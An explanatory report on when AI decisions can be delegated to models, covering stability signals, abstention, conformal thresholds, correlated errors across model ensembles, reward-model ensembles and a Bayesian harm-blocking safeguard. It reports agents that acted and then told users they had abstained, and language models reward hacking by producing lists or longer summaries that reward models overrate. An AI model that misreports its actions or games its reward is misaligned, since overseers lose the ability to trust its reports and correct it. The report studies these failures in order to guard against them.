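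More self-consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, after adjusting for medical exam scores. By the study's estimate, a model scoring 0.8 for consistency, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, has about 40 percent higher odds of repeating a mistake than one scoring 0.5. Much of this link comes from one of the twelve tests, which checks whether a model will give an answer with incomplete reasoning and then approve it. The corresponding failure in medicine is broadly correct advice that leaves out when to seek urgent care, an omission that a model that approves its own incomplete answers won't catch.

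This result rests on ten models and is only moderately significant ($p = 0.036$). A model that tends to approve whatever it sees would score as consistent without applying any concept steadily. The link between consistency and mistakes also holds only between models. Within a single model, greater consistency about a medical concept did not predict more mistakes about it ($p = 0.66$), so the study gives no reason to distrust a particular answer because it is stable. It does count against choosing a medical model for its self-consistency.

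### Requiring the right answer every time

With an answer key, a tester can require a model to be right on every attempt, not just stable. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied this standard in November 2026 to 18 models from leading developers. Its 544 questions come in families of four close variants and are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam.

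The best five models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single attempt. When they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and the variants in a family, their scores averaged 85.8 percent and ranged from 80.5 to 92.4. Pictures accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers across the benchmark. The authors started from questions that at least one of five earlier models had failed, so these figures don't estimate how often the models fail on ordinary simple tasks.

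By this standard, a model that miscounted the mugs the same way every time would score zero, however stable its answers were. The best five models succeeded at least once in every family, so they could do every type of task in at least some cases. A user who compared their answers across a family would therefore have some chance of noticing a failure, even without the answer key. But a model can be right about three pictures and consistently wrong about the fourth, and asking about the fourth again would not reveal the error.

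## Acting on stable answers and referring the rest to people

An organisation can let the AI decide the cases in which its answer is stable and send the others to a person. This is a kind of selective prediction, in which a system answers only when a confidence signal passes a threshold.

The basic rule for when to abstain goes back to C. K. Chow in 1957. In Chow's model, as *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes it, abstaining has a fixed cost. Call that cost $c$, the cost of a wrong answer $L$, and the probability that the answer is wrong $e$. Answering then has an expected cost of $eL$, so the rule is

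$$\text{answer if } eL < c, \text{ otherwise abstain}$$

If a wrong answer carries a loss of $L = 1$ and abstaining carries a loss of $c = 0.2$, the system should answer only when it is more than 80 percent sure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that this rule doesn't require the exact probability, since 88 percent sure and 96 percent sure lead to the same decision. A crude signal such as stability can therefore be enough. The organisation only needs to know whether the error rate is below $c/L$ for stable answers and for unstable answers, measured separately.

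### The share of cases answered and the errors among them

Raising the threshold usually lowers the error rate among the answers that remain but leaves more cases for people. A risk-coverage curve plots this trade-off. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains how to draw one from cases with known answers. The method ranks the cases from most to least confident, then goes down the list, recording at each step the share of cases answered so far (the coverage) and the error rate among them (the selective risk). The area under the curve is the average of those error rates, so a smaller area means a better signal.

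The finance exams provide two points on such a curve. Answering everything gives an error rate of 8.7 percent, and answering only the stable 89.7 percent of cases gives 5.8 percent. With a useless signal, the error rate would stay at 8.7 percent however few cases the system answered. A perfect signal would rank all the wrong answers last, so answering the top 89.7 percent of cases would produce no errors.

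A stricter threshold hardly helps. Even when Zhang and colleagues required a perfect stability score, at least 5.6 percent of the answers that passed were wrong. The test can't reduce this error rate further, because all the remaining answers have the same score.

Stability is more useful for choosing which cases to review when time is limited. In 1,000 cases like these, about 87 answers are wrong. A team that can review only 103 cases would find about 9 of the errors by picking cases at random, and about 35 by picking the unstable ones.

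### What an error has to cost before review is worthwhile

Suppose a review costs 1, the reviewer is always right, and the stability test is free. By Chow's rule, delegating a stable case is cheaper than reviewing it if an error costs less than 1/0.058, or about 17. For an unstable case, the limit is 1/0.337, or about 3. The table gives the total cost of three policies for 100 cases.

| Cost of one error | Delegate everything | Review only unstable cases | Review everything |
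|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | 21 | 100 |
| 5 | 43 | 36 | 100 |
| 10 | 87 | 63 | 100 |
| 15 | 130 | 89 | 100 |
| 20 | 174 | 115 | 100 |

The test changes what to do only when an error costs between 3 and 17. Delegating every case costs least below that range, and reviewing every case costs least above it. The saving is largest when an error costs about 11.5. At that point, delegating everything and reviewing everything each cost 100, while reviewing only the unstable cases costs about 70.

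If a review takes a specialist ten minutes, seventeen reviews take about three hours. Giving a lung to the wrong patient is far worse than using three hours of a specialist's time, so if an AI's stable rankings were wrong as often as these exam answers, people would have to check all of them.

How bad an error is compared with a review is also a value judgement. Two managers who accept every number above will disagree about delegating stable cases if one thinks an error is as bad as 10 reviews and the other thinks it is as bad as 30. So the decision to delegate can depend on whose values are used, even when the verdicts are stable under every plausible change of values.

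A stronger signal than stability would justify delegating decisions where errors cost more. *FormaFin* (2026) checks language models' answers to questions about loan covenants, the conditions that a borrower has to meet. A small model translates each covenant into a formula, and the system accepts another model's answer only if it matches the formula's result. Mistral-7B, a weak model, answered 24.1 percent of the questions correctly, but 99.0 percent of the answers that the system accepted from it were right. Passing this check multiplied the odds of being correct by about 300, compared with 1.5 for stability in the finance exams, and would justify delegating accepted answers until an error cost about 100 times as much as a review. However, roughly three quarters of Mistral-7B's answers failed the check. The check is also possible only because a covenant question has a computable answer,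 and no formula could confirm that patients under 18 should get 20 points.

### When the reviewer also makes mistakes

Human reviewers are not always right. If the reviewer's own error rate is $r$, a review costs $1 + rL$ on average. Delegating is then cheaper when

$$L < \frac{1}{e-r}$$

and it is cheaper at any $L$ if the reviewer errs at least as often as the AI.

| Reviewer's error rate | Delegate stable cases if an error costs less than | Delegate unstable cases if an error costs less than |
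|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17 | 3.0 |
| 3% | 35 | 3.3 |
| 5% | 120 | 3.5 |
| 6% | No limit | 3.6 |

The reviewer's error rate barely affects the limit for unstable cases, but it almost entirely determines the limit for stable ones. If her error rate rises from 5 to 6 percent, the rule for stable cases changes from "review if an error costs more than 120" to "never review". Few organisations know their reviewers' error rates to within a percentage point.

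The table uses the same error rate for her on both kinds of case. Suppose instead that the unstable cases are hard for everybody, and she gets 2 percent of the stable cases and 40 percent of the unstable ones wrong. The AI gets only 33.7 percent of the unstable cases wrong, so sending those to her makes the results worse. Once an error costs more than 26, the best policy would be to have her review the stable cases and to delegate the unstable ones to the AI, which is the opposite of the usual arrangement.

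Learning to defer takes the person's mistakes into account. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing the method by including the human expert's decisions in the loss that training minimises. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a system that can either predict or hand the case to an expert. Training treats handing over as one more possible answer and penalises it when the expert would get the case wrong. The system therefore learns to keep some cases it is unsure about, if the expert does even worse on them, and to hand over some it is fairly confident about. The aim is for the system and the expert together to do better than either would alone.

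This needs a record of the expert's answers to cases where the right answer later became known. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists further limits of its analysis, which assumes a fixed mix of cases and leaves out changes in the experts' behaviour or availability. The assumption that experts don't change becomes doubtful once the system is in use. A doctor whose record comes from ordinary days may do worse when the AI sends her only difficult cases.

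### Whether current models know when to abstain

A model could also make the referral itself, by saying that it doesn't know. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise, have no known answer, or depend on personal viewpoint, and one dataset consists of moral dilemmas.

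Abstention ranged from near-perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost none on a medical set that left out key details. Larger models did hardly any better than small ones. In two comparisons, extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by an average of 24 percent, even though it improved accuracy. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer. A prompt describing when not to answer helped, without making the models much more likely to decline answerable questions.

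These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and there has been progress since. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tests models on difficult factual questions. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. When the test launched, the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 on the current version (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*).

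The company also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't fully correct. Some of the strongest models have high rates. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol. The company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

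A model can have a high rate even when most of its answers are right. Fable's accuracy is 79 percent, and its score of 67 implies that it answers about 12 percent of all the questions wrongly. Those wrong answers make up 57 percent of the questions it fails to answer correctly, but such questions are only 21 percent of the total. The same arithmetic, ignoring partial answers, gives each model a point on a risk-coverage chart.

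| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Error rate among questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 13% |

If people review every case the model declines and make no mistakes, Fable has the lowest total cost of the three models when an error costs less than about four times as much as a review, and Argon has the lowest when an error costs more than about five times as much. The best model to delegate to therefore depends on the cost of an error as well as on the model's knowledge.

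More reasoning may still make models less willing to decline. Carbon's hallucination rate rises from 4 percent at medium reasoning effort to 11 percent at high effort. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) found an effect in the same direction in the GPT 5.4 family, using 6,069 pictures paired with instructions for a robot. When an instruction could refer to any of several objects in the picture, the six models tested abstained 2.6 percent of the time.

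Agents have to abstain before they act, which is harder than declining to answer. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair and stop on the other, which contains a single change such as a missing detail or two conflicting records. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5 percent of pairs. On average, the models were right on 80.6 percent of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1 percent of those they should have stopped.

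The two tasks in each pair differ in a fact that matters, so an agent that goes ahead with both is wrong about one of them. Because its decision stays the same, a stability test that included these pairs would reward the error. *Twin Worlds* (2026) proposes a kind of abstention that avoids this problem by testing whether a model's output is consistent with the evidence it received.

The agents were no more careful when an action would change something, such as a booking or a bank balance, than when they only had to report information. Some cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 115 runs, an agent acted and then told the user that it had abstained. An organisation that relied on the agents' own reports would have counted those cases as safely referred.

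A separate check seems to work better than relying on a model to abstain while it solves the problem. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) used a second request for each tax question to ask the model whether the facts contradicted each other, and counted a yes as an abstention. This recovered 70 to 83 percent of the abstentions and reduced accuracy on sound questions by at most 5.1 points. Training a model to abstain may help less than it seems to, since *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) finds that the apparent benefit comes mostly from better answers rather than better decisions about when to answer.

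### Setting the threshold with a guarantee

Conformal abstention is a way to choose the confidence threshold so that the error rate stays below a stated limit. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) introduced it for language models in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*. They measure confidence by how closely several responses to the same question match, which is a form of stability.

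The method needs $n$ calibration questions with known answers. For each possible threshold $\lambda$, count the questions $k(\lambda)$ that the model would both answer and get wrong. Then choose the lowest threshold for which

$$\frac{k(\lambda)+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable error rate. With 999 questions and a limit of 5 percent, the model may get at most 49 of them wrong. The probability that it will answer the next question wrongly is then at most 5 percent, on average over the possible sets of calibration questions. This holds even if the confidence signal is poor, although a poor signal makes the model abstain more.

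The guarantee covers the probability that the model answers *and* is wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this from the probability that the model is wrong when it does answer. The two are close in the finance exams, at 5.2 and 5.8 percent. But a system that answered only 10 percent of cases and got half of those wrong would still meet a 5 percent limit on the first probability. Anyone acting on an answer cares about the second, which the paper's method targets.

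The calibration questions must also come from the same source as the future ones. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) explicitly assumes that the calibration pairs are sampled from the true data distribution. A hospital that calibrates on last year's patients has no guarantee after a new treatment changes who needs a transplant. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) studies a version that drops this assumption and keeps learning from feedback on its decisions. This works well when feedback comes quickly, but feedback on a transplant can take years.

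### Errors that fall on one group

The average error rate can also fall while one group's error rate rises. Jones and colleagues found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) that selective rules can widen gaps in accuracy between groups, and they warn that anyone who looks only at the average will think the rule is working well.

Referring unstable decisions to people can lower an AI's overall error rate while raising it for a small group. Suppose an AI gets 45 of 900 cases wrong in a large group and 20 of 100 wrong in a small one. In the large group, its mistakes tend to be unstable, so a stability test refers 90 cases, including 30 of the errors. In the small group, all the mistakes come from one faulty assumption and are stable, so the 10 cases referred are all ones the AI got right. The error rate among the cases left to the AI falls from 6.5 to 3.9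 percent overall and from 5 to 1.9 percent in the large group, but rises from 20 to 22 percent in the small group. An error like the race-based kidney estimate could produce this pattern, because it was systematic and affected only some patients.

Jones and colleagues also found that selective rules can still work well if the model is equally accurate for each group before it abstains. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) describes the training method they used as a remedy, group distributionally robust optimisation, which focuses on the group with the worst results. The method requires somebody to know which groups matter. It also does not settle whether a rule is fair if it sends one group to human review, and so to a longer wait, more often than another.

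### Thresholds that no longer fit the cases

The limit of 17 in the cost example applies only to cases like those in the finance exams, and it varied even among them. On FinQA, the collection of calculations from financial tables, at least 7.5 percent of stable answers were wrong, so the limit there is 13 or lower. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing a stability filter on a small sample with known answers before using it in a new field, and publishing the error rate among the answers that pass.

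However, the sample can't be very small. If 6 of 100 stable answers are wrong, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true error rate is about 2 to 13 percent, so the limit could be from 8 to 45. The check also has to be repeated, because an update to the model or a change in the cases can alter the error rate without making any answer less stable.

### Reviewers who trust the label

Suppose the organisation decides that an error is costly enough for people to check even the stable cases. A reviewer who sees the AI's answer marked "stable" may simply approve it, a tendency called automation bias. If she catches only half of the AI's errors and introduces none of her own, checking stable cases is worthwhile only when an error costs more than about 34, twice the previous limit. If she catches a fifth, the limit is about 86. Her approval would then add little protection, even though a person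 formally decided every case.

The organisation can measure this by slipping in cases it knows the AI got wrong and counting how many the reviewer catches. It can also hide the AI's verdict and the label until she has decided for herself. She should still see the facts the AI found, such as a test result buried in an old record. In the game with the box, referring cases to Alice helped only if she learned which amount the adviser had ruled out.

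## Agreement among several models

If human reviewers tend to approve whatever the AI marks as stable, an organisation might use additional models instead of additional reviewers. It would give each case to an ensemble (several models, or several versions of one model) and delegate the decision whenever their answers match.

Agreement among several models is stronger evidence when the models make mistakes for different reasons. Suppose five models each get 20 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, all five are wrong together on $0.2^5$, or about 0.03 percent, of the questions, and a unanimous answer is right 1,024 times for every time it is wrong. If every error instead has the same cause, such as a mistaken textbook in all the training data, the five models always agree and are all wrong on 20 percent of the questions, so the other four answers add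 no information to the first.

| Cause of the errors | All five right | All five wrong | Odds that a unanimous answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 32.8% | 0.03% | 1,024 to 1 |
| One shared cause on 5% of questions, otherwise independent | 40.2% | 5.0% | 8 to 1 |
| One shared cause for every error | 80% | 20% | 4 to 1 |

In the middle row, the shared cause accounts for only a quarter of each model's errors but nearly all the unanimous ones. Adding models makes unanimity even weaker evidence. Ten models of this kind would all give the right answer to 17 percent of the questions and the same wrong answer to 5 percent. These odds of 3.4 to 1 are lower than a single model's, because independent errors often prevent unanimity on the right answer, while the shared cause leads every model to the same wrong one. A single dissent among the ten would be a good sign, since it would rule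 out the shared cause.

For scores and numerical estimates, correlation limits how much averaging helps. If $J$ models' errors each have variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two models' errors is $\rho$, Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the variance of the average error as

$$\rho\,\sigma^2+\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{J}$$

Averaging five models with uncorrelated errors cuts the error variance to a fifth of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.4, averaging five models cuts the variance only to 0.52 of a single model's, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.4. In general, $J$ models whose errors have correlation $\rho$ reduce the variance as much as $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$ independent models would. At a correlation of 0.4, five models are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to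 just under 2.5.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Software engineers tested the assumption of independence long before language models existed. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported on 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately from the same specification, for a system that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The programs were very reliable, and six of them handled a million test inputs without a failure. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as independence would predict. When Knight, Leveson and Susan Brilliant later traced the faults, they found that some students had made the same logical mistake, while others had made different mistakes that showed up on the same awkward inputs. Keeping the programmers apart had not kept their errors apart. (A backup that runs the same code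 as the main computer, as on the rocket Ariane 501, has no independence to begin with.)

Language models have more in common than those students did, since their developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used hundreds of models' answers from two public leaderboards, HELM and HuggingFace, to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Ding made a similar comparison between GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions.

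| Models compared | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 71 models on HELM | 60% | 33% |
| Kim and colleagues, 349 models on HuggingFace | 42% | 13% |
| Ding, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 31% |
| Ding, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 38% |
| Ding, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% | 27% |

Ding calculated the chance figures to account for each model's tendency to favour certain answer positions. With only 12 to 15 shared errors per pair, the excess over chance is statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. In the much larger leaderboard data, Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differ. An organisation that picks the most accurate models for its ensemble may therefore be picking those whose errors overlap most.

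In the finance exams, Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,264 items that both models had faced. Both gave stable wrong answers to 159 of them, which the study puts at about 3.5 times the 45 expected by chance. That ratio probably understates the overlap, because the figure of 45 seems to cover all errors, stable or not, and the models shared 282 of those, or 6.3 times as many. The same numbers imply that when one model was wrong, the other was also wrong about 64 percent of the time. Some of this overlap arises because hard questions are hard for both models, but shared errors can mislead a person who relies on the models' agreement, whatever their cause.

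A few of the errors that models appear to share are mistakes by the examiner. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 160 questions that 37 models all got wrong and traces some of the strongest agreement to flaws in the test. Ding found six questions that all four models missed, including one on which every model chose D and the answer key said B. Faulty answer keys don't explain most of the correlation between models' errors, however. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of 15 small models on rough numerical estimates had a correlation of about 0.65 by robust measures, which would make them equivalent to about one and a half independent models. An audit flagged 5.5 percent of the answers in the key as doubtful, and removing them changed the average shared error by only about 5 percent.

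*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about unanimity. Kohli gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of the pairs, and the best single model on 71.8 percent. Nine models with the same individual accuracy but independent errors would have reached about 94 percent by majority vote. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

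All nine models agreed on 319 pairs, and 9.1 percent of those unanimous answers were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02 percent. Unanimity was still useful evidence that an answer was right. Kohli's counts imply that the models were unanimous on 40 percent of the pairs the panel got right and 10 percent of those it got wrong, a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. The ratio for a single model's stability in the finance exams was 1.5, but the tasks are too different for a fair comparison. Some of the errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which the 100 people disagreed.

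Correlated judgements can also deny people a second chance. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, the share was about 20 percent. Many of those applicants may be unsuitable, but if one model misjudges a suitable applicant, the others are more likely to do the same, so applying to 20 firms gives that applicant fewer than 20 independent chances.

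### Whether a more varied ensemble helps

The usual advice is to combine models from different developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may achieve little. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the rate at which both accept the same false claim is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

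If two models from one family each accept 10 percent of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same 4.2 percent of false claims. Replacing one with a model from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26. But if the replacement accepts 15 percent of false claims, the shared rate is 4.3 percent, so the added variety hasn't reduced shared errors.

Those two correlations are averages across 15 open models. Gorbett and colleagues measured them by using a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the rate of shared false acceptance only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of classifier, such pairing raised the rate from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

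They also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key, using pairs of opposite claims such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. Two models that accept both claims share an error, whichever claim is true. After a correction for the models' bias towards "yes", this check caught between 30 and 78 percent of the shared errors in written answers. It misses the rest because it can't distinguish two models that accept the false claim and reject the true one from two models that are right.

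Correlations between pairs of models can also hide how often all the models are wrong together. Imagine three models that are each wrong on half of a set of questions, with every pair wrong together on a quarter of them, as if their errors were independent. All three might be wrong on the same quarter of the questions and otherwise err one at a time. Or they might err only in pairs, so that one of them is always right. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general point and measures the gap with 67 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, so no vote among them could have got those problems right. That is 5.2 percent of the problems, whereas the pairwise correlations predict about 2.3 percent, though with only 17 such problems the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8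 percent.

A majority vote can be wrong even when at least one model in the ensemble is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of the models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent. The best single model scored 90.5 percent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, so the wrong option often won the vote.

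### Reward models as perturbed values

All these tests concern facts or the meaning of sentences. Reward models come closer to showing what happens when a system's values change slightly. A reward model is a program that scores a language model's responses by how much people would like them. Developers show people pairs of responses, record which one they prefer, and fit the scores $r$ so that

$$P(\text{people prefer } B \text{ to } A)=\sigma\big(r(B)-r(A)\big)$$

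where $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability. They then train the language model to earn high scores. Because the scores are imperfect, it can learn to produce responses that score well but that people would dislike, which researchers call reward hacking.

To build an ensemble, developers can repeat the training with different random seeds, which change some of the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Each reward model then fits the same human choices with slightly different values. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five in this way and tried two cautious rules for combining their scores:

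$$\min_i r_i \qquad\text{or}\qquad \bar r-\lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2$$

The first rule uses the lowest score. The second uses the average minus a penalty for disagreement, whose size depends on $\lambda$. Suppose one response gets scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7 from five reward models, and another gets 2.5 from all five. The first response has the higher plain average, 3 to 2.5, because of one outlying score. The second response ranks higher under both rules, by 2.5 to 2 on the lowest score and by 2.5 to 1 on the penalised average with $\lambda = 0.5$.

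Coste and colleagues found that both rules practically eliminated reward hacking when the language model wrote many responses and kept the one with the best score. When they used the scores to train the language model further, they also had to add a small penalty for drifting from the original model. However, these experiments used a larger reward model in place of human judgement.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used real human preferences in *Helping or Herding?* and reached a less optimistic conclusion. For each task and model size, they built 25 reward models from five language models that had been trained separately on general text. The reward models were about equally accurate on responses like those in their training data, but they disagreed much more about responses from a language model trained against one of them, especially if they came from different starting models.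 An ensemble is useful because of this disagreement. In one summarisation test, summaries chosen by the average score of reward models with different starting models beat ordinary ones 90 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for reward models with the same starting model and 85 percent for a single reward model.

Some reward hacks still got high scores from every member of the ensemble. After training for helpfulness, about half of the language model's answers were lists, compared with only about 8 percent of the answers people had preferred. Summaries doubled in length, although people had only slightly preferred longer ones, and training for factual accuracy produced summaries with fewer numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to register uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad responses in their training data. Training can push the language model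 far from that boundary, to responses for which all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. If all five give a useless list a 7, the average and lowest scores are both 7, and the penalty for disagreement is zero.

Later work explains this limit but does not remove it. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that as an ensemble grows, training on its average score approaches training on the average of all the reward models that the procedure could have produced. The errors cancel if that average matches what people want, but if it favours lists more than people do, a larger ensemble reproduces that bias more exactly.

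Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't reveal a shared error. Five scores of 7 look the same whether the response deserves a 7 or a 2, so detecting the error requires an outside check. Searching through more responses also makes such errors more dangerous, because the search favours responses that all the reward models overrate. Apart from a fixed offset, their upper limit on the overrating grows with $\sqrt{\log K}$, where $K$ is the number of responses searched, so it doubles between 10 responses and 10,000.

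Experiments agree with the theory. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained on school mathematics with several models judging its answers. Its reward rose more smoothly than with one judge, but late in training the reward kept rising while true accuracy fell. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that leading reward models still have biases and suggests that widely shared preference data spreads a bias towards certain models' writing styles. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that need fewer computing resources because they give one network several scoring outputs or average the parameters of several reward models. Sharing more parts in this way may lose some of the variety that Eisenstein and colleagues found valuable.

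### Can false models agree on the truth?

Philosophers of science have argued about agreement among models since 1966, when the biologist Richard Levins defended it as a method. Every model in population biology simplifies, so a result might come from the simplification instead of the biology. Levins proposed building several models that simplify in different ways and trusting the results they share, and he wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." His example was a set of different models that all predicted that species in uncertain environments evolve broad niches.

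Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993. If we know that one of the models is true, whatever they all imply must be true. But if we know that they are all false, or don't know whether any is true, Orzack and Sober saw no reason to believe a result just because the models share it. They also doubted that the models were independent, since models of the same subject usually share assumptions, and the result may come from those assumptions.

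Taken literally, the objection is too demanding. In the opening example, none of the five models is always right, but if their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is almost certainly right. The argument requires evidence that each model is reliable and that their errors are independent. Orzack and Sober could fairly reply that a theorist comparing simplified models rarely has such evidence. The measurements of language models suggest that independence is the harder condition to meet.

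Levins answered that he had never meant agreement among models to replace observation. His models share a core of assumptions that biologists can check separately, and differ in their other assumptions. If a result follows whatever those other assumptions are, it depends only on the core. On this reading, robustness shows which assumptions a conclusion doesn't need. The girl's first place in the transplant case, for instance, depended on the survival estimates but not on the exact age allowance.

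Wendy Parker applied similar reasoning to climate models in 2011. She argued that agreement among models shows a prediction is probably true only if there is reason to think that at least one model in the ensemble is probably right about it. The reason might be that the ensemble covers enough of what scientists are unsure about, or that such ensembles have a good record on predictions of that kind. She found that the ensembles of the time did not generally meet these conditions. They were collections of whatever models research centres had built, shared many simplifications, and were not designed to span the uncertainty. Her argument doesn't show that the predictions are wrong, since physical theory and observations can also support them. An ensemble of the leading companies' language models is a similar collection, and nobody designed it to cover the ways an answer could be wrong.

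### Blocking an action when any plausible hypothesis predicts harm

An ensemble can also block actions instead of approving them. Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues analysed such a safeguard in their 2024 paper *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* The AI keeps a set of hypotheses about how the world works and updates the probability of each as evidence comes in. Before the AI acts, the safeguard checks the plausible hypotheses and blocks the action if any of them puts the risk of serious harm above a limit. Suppose hypotheses with a combined probability of 99 percent imply that a drug is safe, and one with a probability of 1 percent implies a 30 percent chance of death. The average risk is 0.3 percent, but the safeguard compares the 30 percent with its limit.

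The guarantee requires the true hypothesis to be in the set and to stay probable enough for the safeguard to consider it. If the true hypothesis starts with probability $w$ and the AI updates correctly, the chance that its probability ever falls below $\delta w$ is at most $\delta$. A safeguard that considers every hypothesis with probability at least $\delta w$ will therefore keep the true one with probability at least $1-\delta$. But in practice nobody knows $w$, and the threshold $\delta w$ can be very low. If $w$ is 1 in 1,000 and $\delta$ is 1 percent, the safeguard has to consider hypotheses with probabilities as low as 1 in 100,000.

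The safeguard needs only one plausible hypothesis to predict enough harm from a particular action in order to block it, even if that hypothesis is wrong about everything else. This is easier to satisfy than Orzack and Sober's condition for trusting agreement, but it still fails if every hypothesis leaves out the same danger. It also depends on how the hypotheses define harm. If all of them ignore, say, the loss of a person's liberty, the safeguard will not block an action for causing that loss.

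Under a rule this cautious, one alarming hypothesis can block a good action, much as a single extreme moral theory could keep an ambulance off the road. Blocking is reasonable when waiting is safe. But in the clinic with one dose and three patients, some plausible hypothesis may predict a death whichever patient the doctor treats. The rule would then block all three choices, as well as doing nothing if it counts that as an action.

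## Experiments that change the values, the weights or the facts

Reward models that differ only in their random seeds have different values by accident. In other experiments, researchers deliberately change, for example, the way a narrator tells a story, the people affected in it or the numbers inside the model, and check whether the verdict changes. The result is hard to interpret unless we know whether the change should have affected the verdict.

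### Retelling the same quarrel

On Reddit's forum "Am I the Asshole", people describe a quarrel they had and ask strangers who was at fault. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave 2,939 of these posts from early 2025 to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. A fifth model rewrote each post in eleven ways meant to leave the conflict intact. Two people checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that the conflict was intact in all of them.

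| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Surface edits, such as a sentence about the weather | 7.5% |
| One sentence of persuasion, such as "my friends agree with me" | 10.8% |
| A new point of view | 24.3% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the same instructions to the system prompt, where developers put standing orders | 22.5% |
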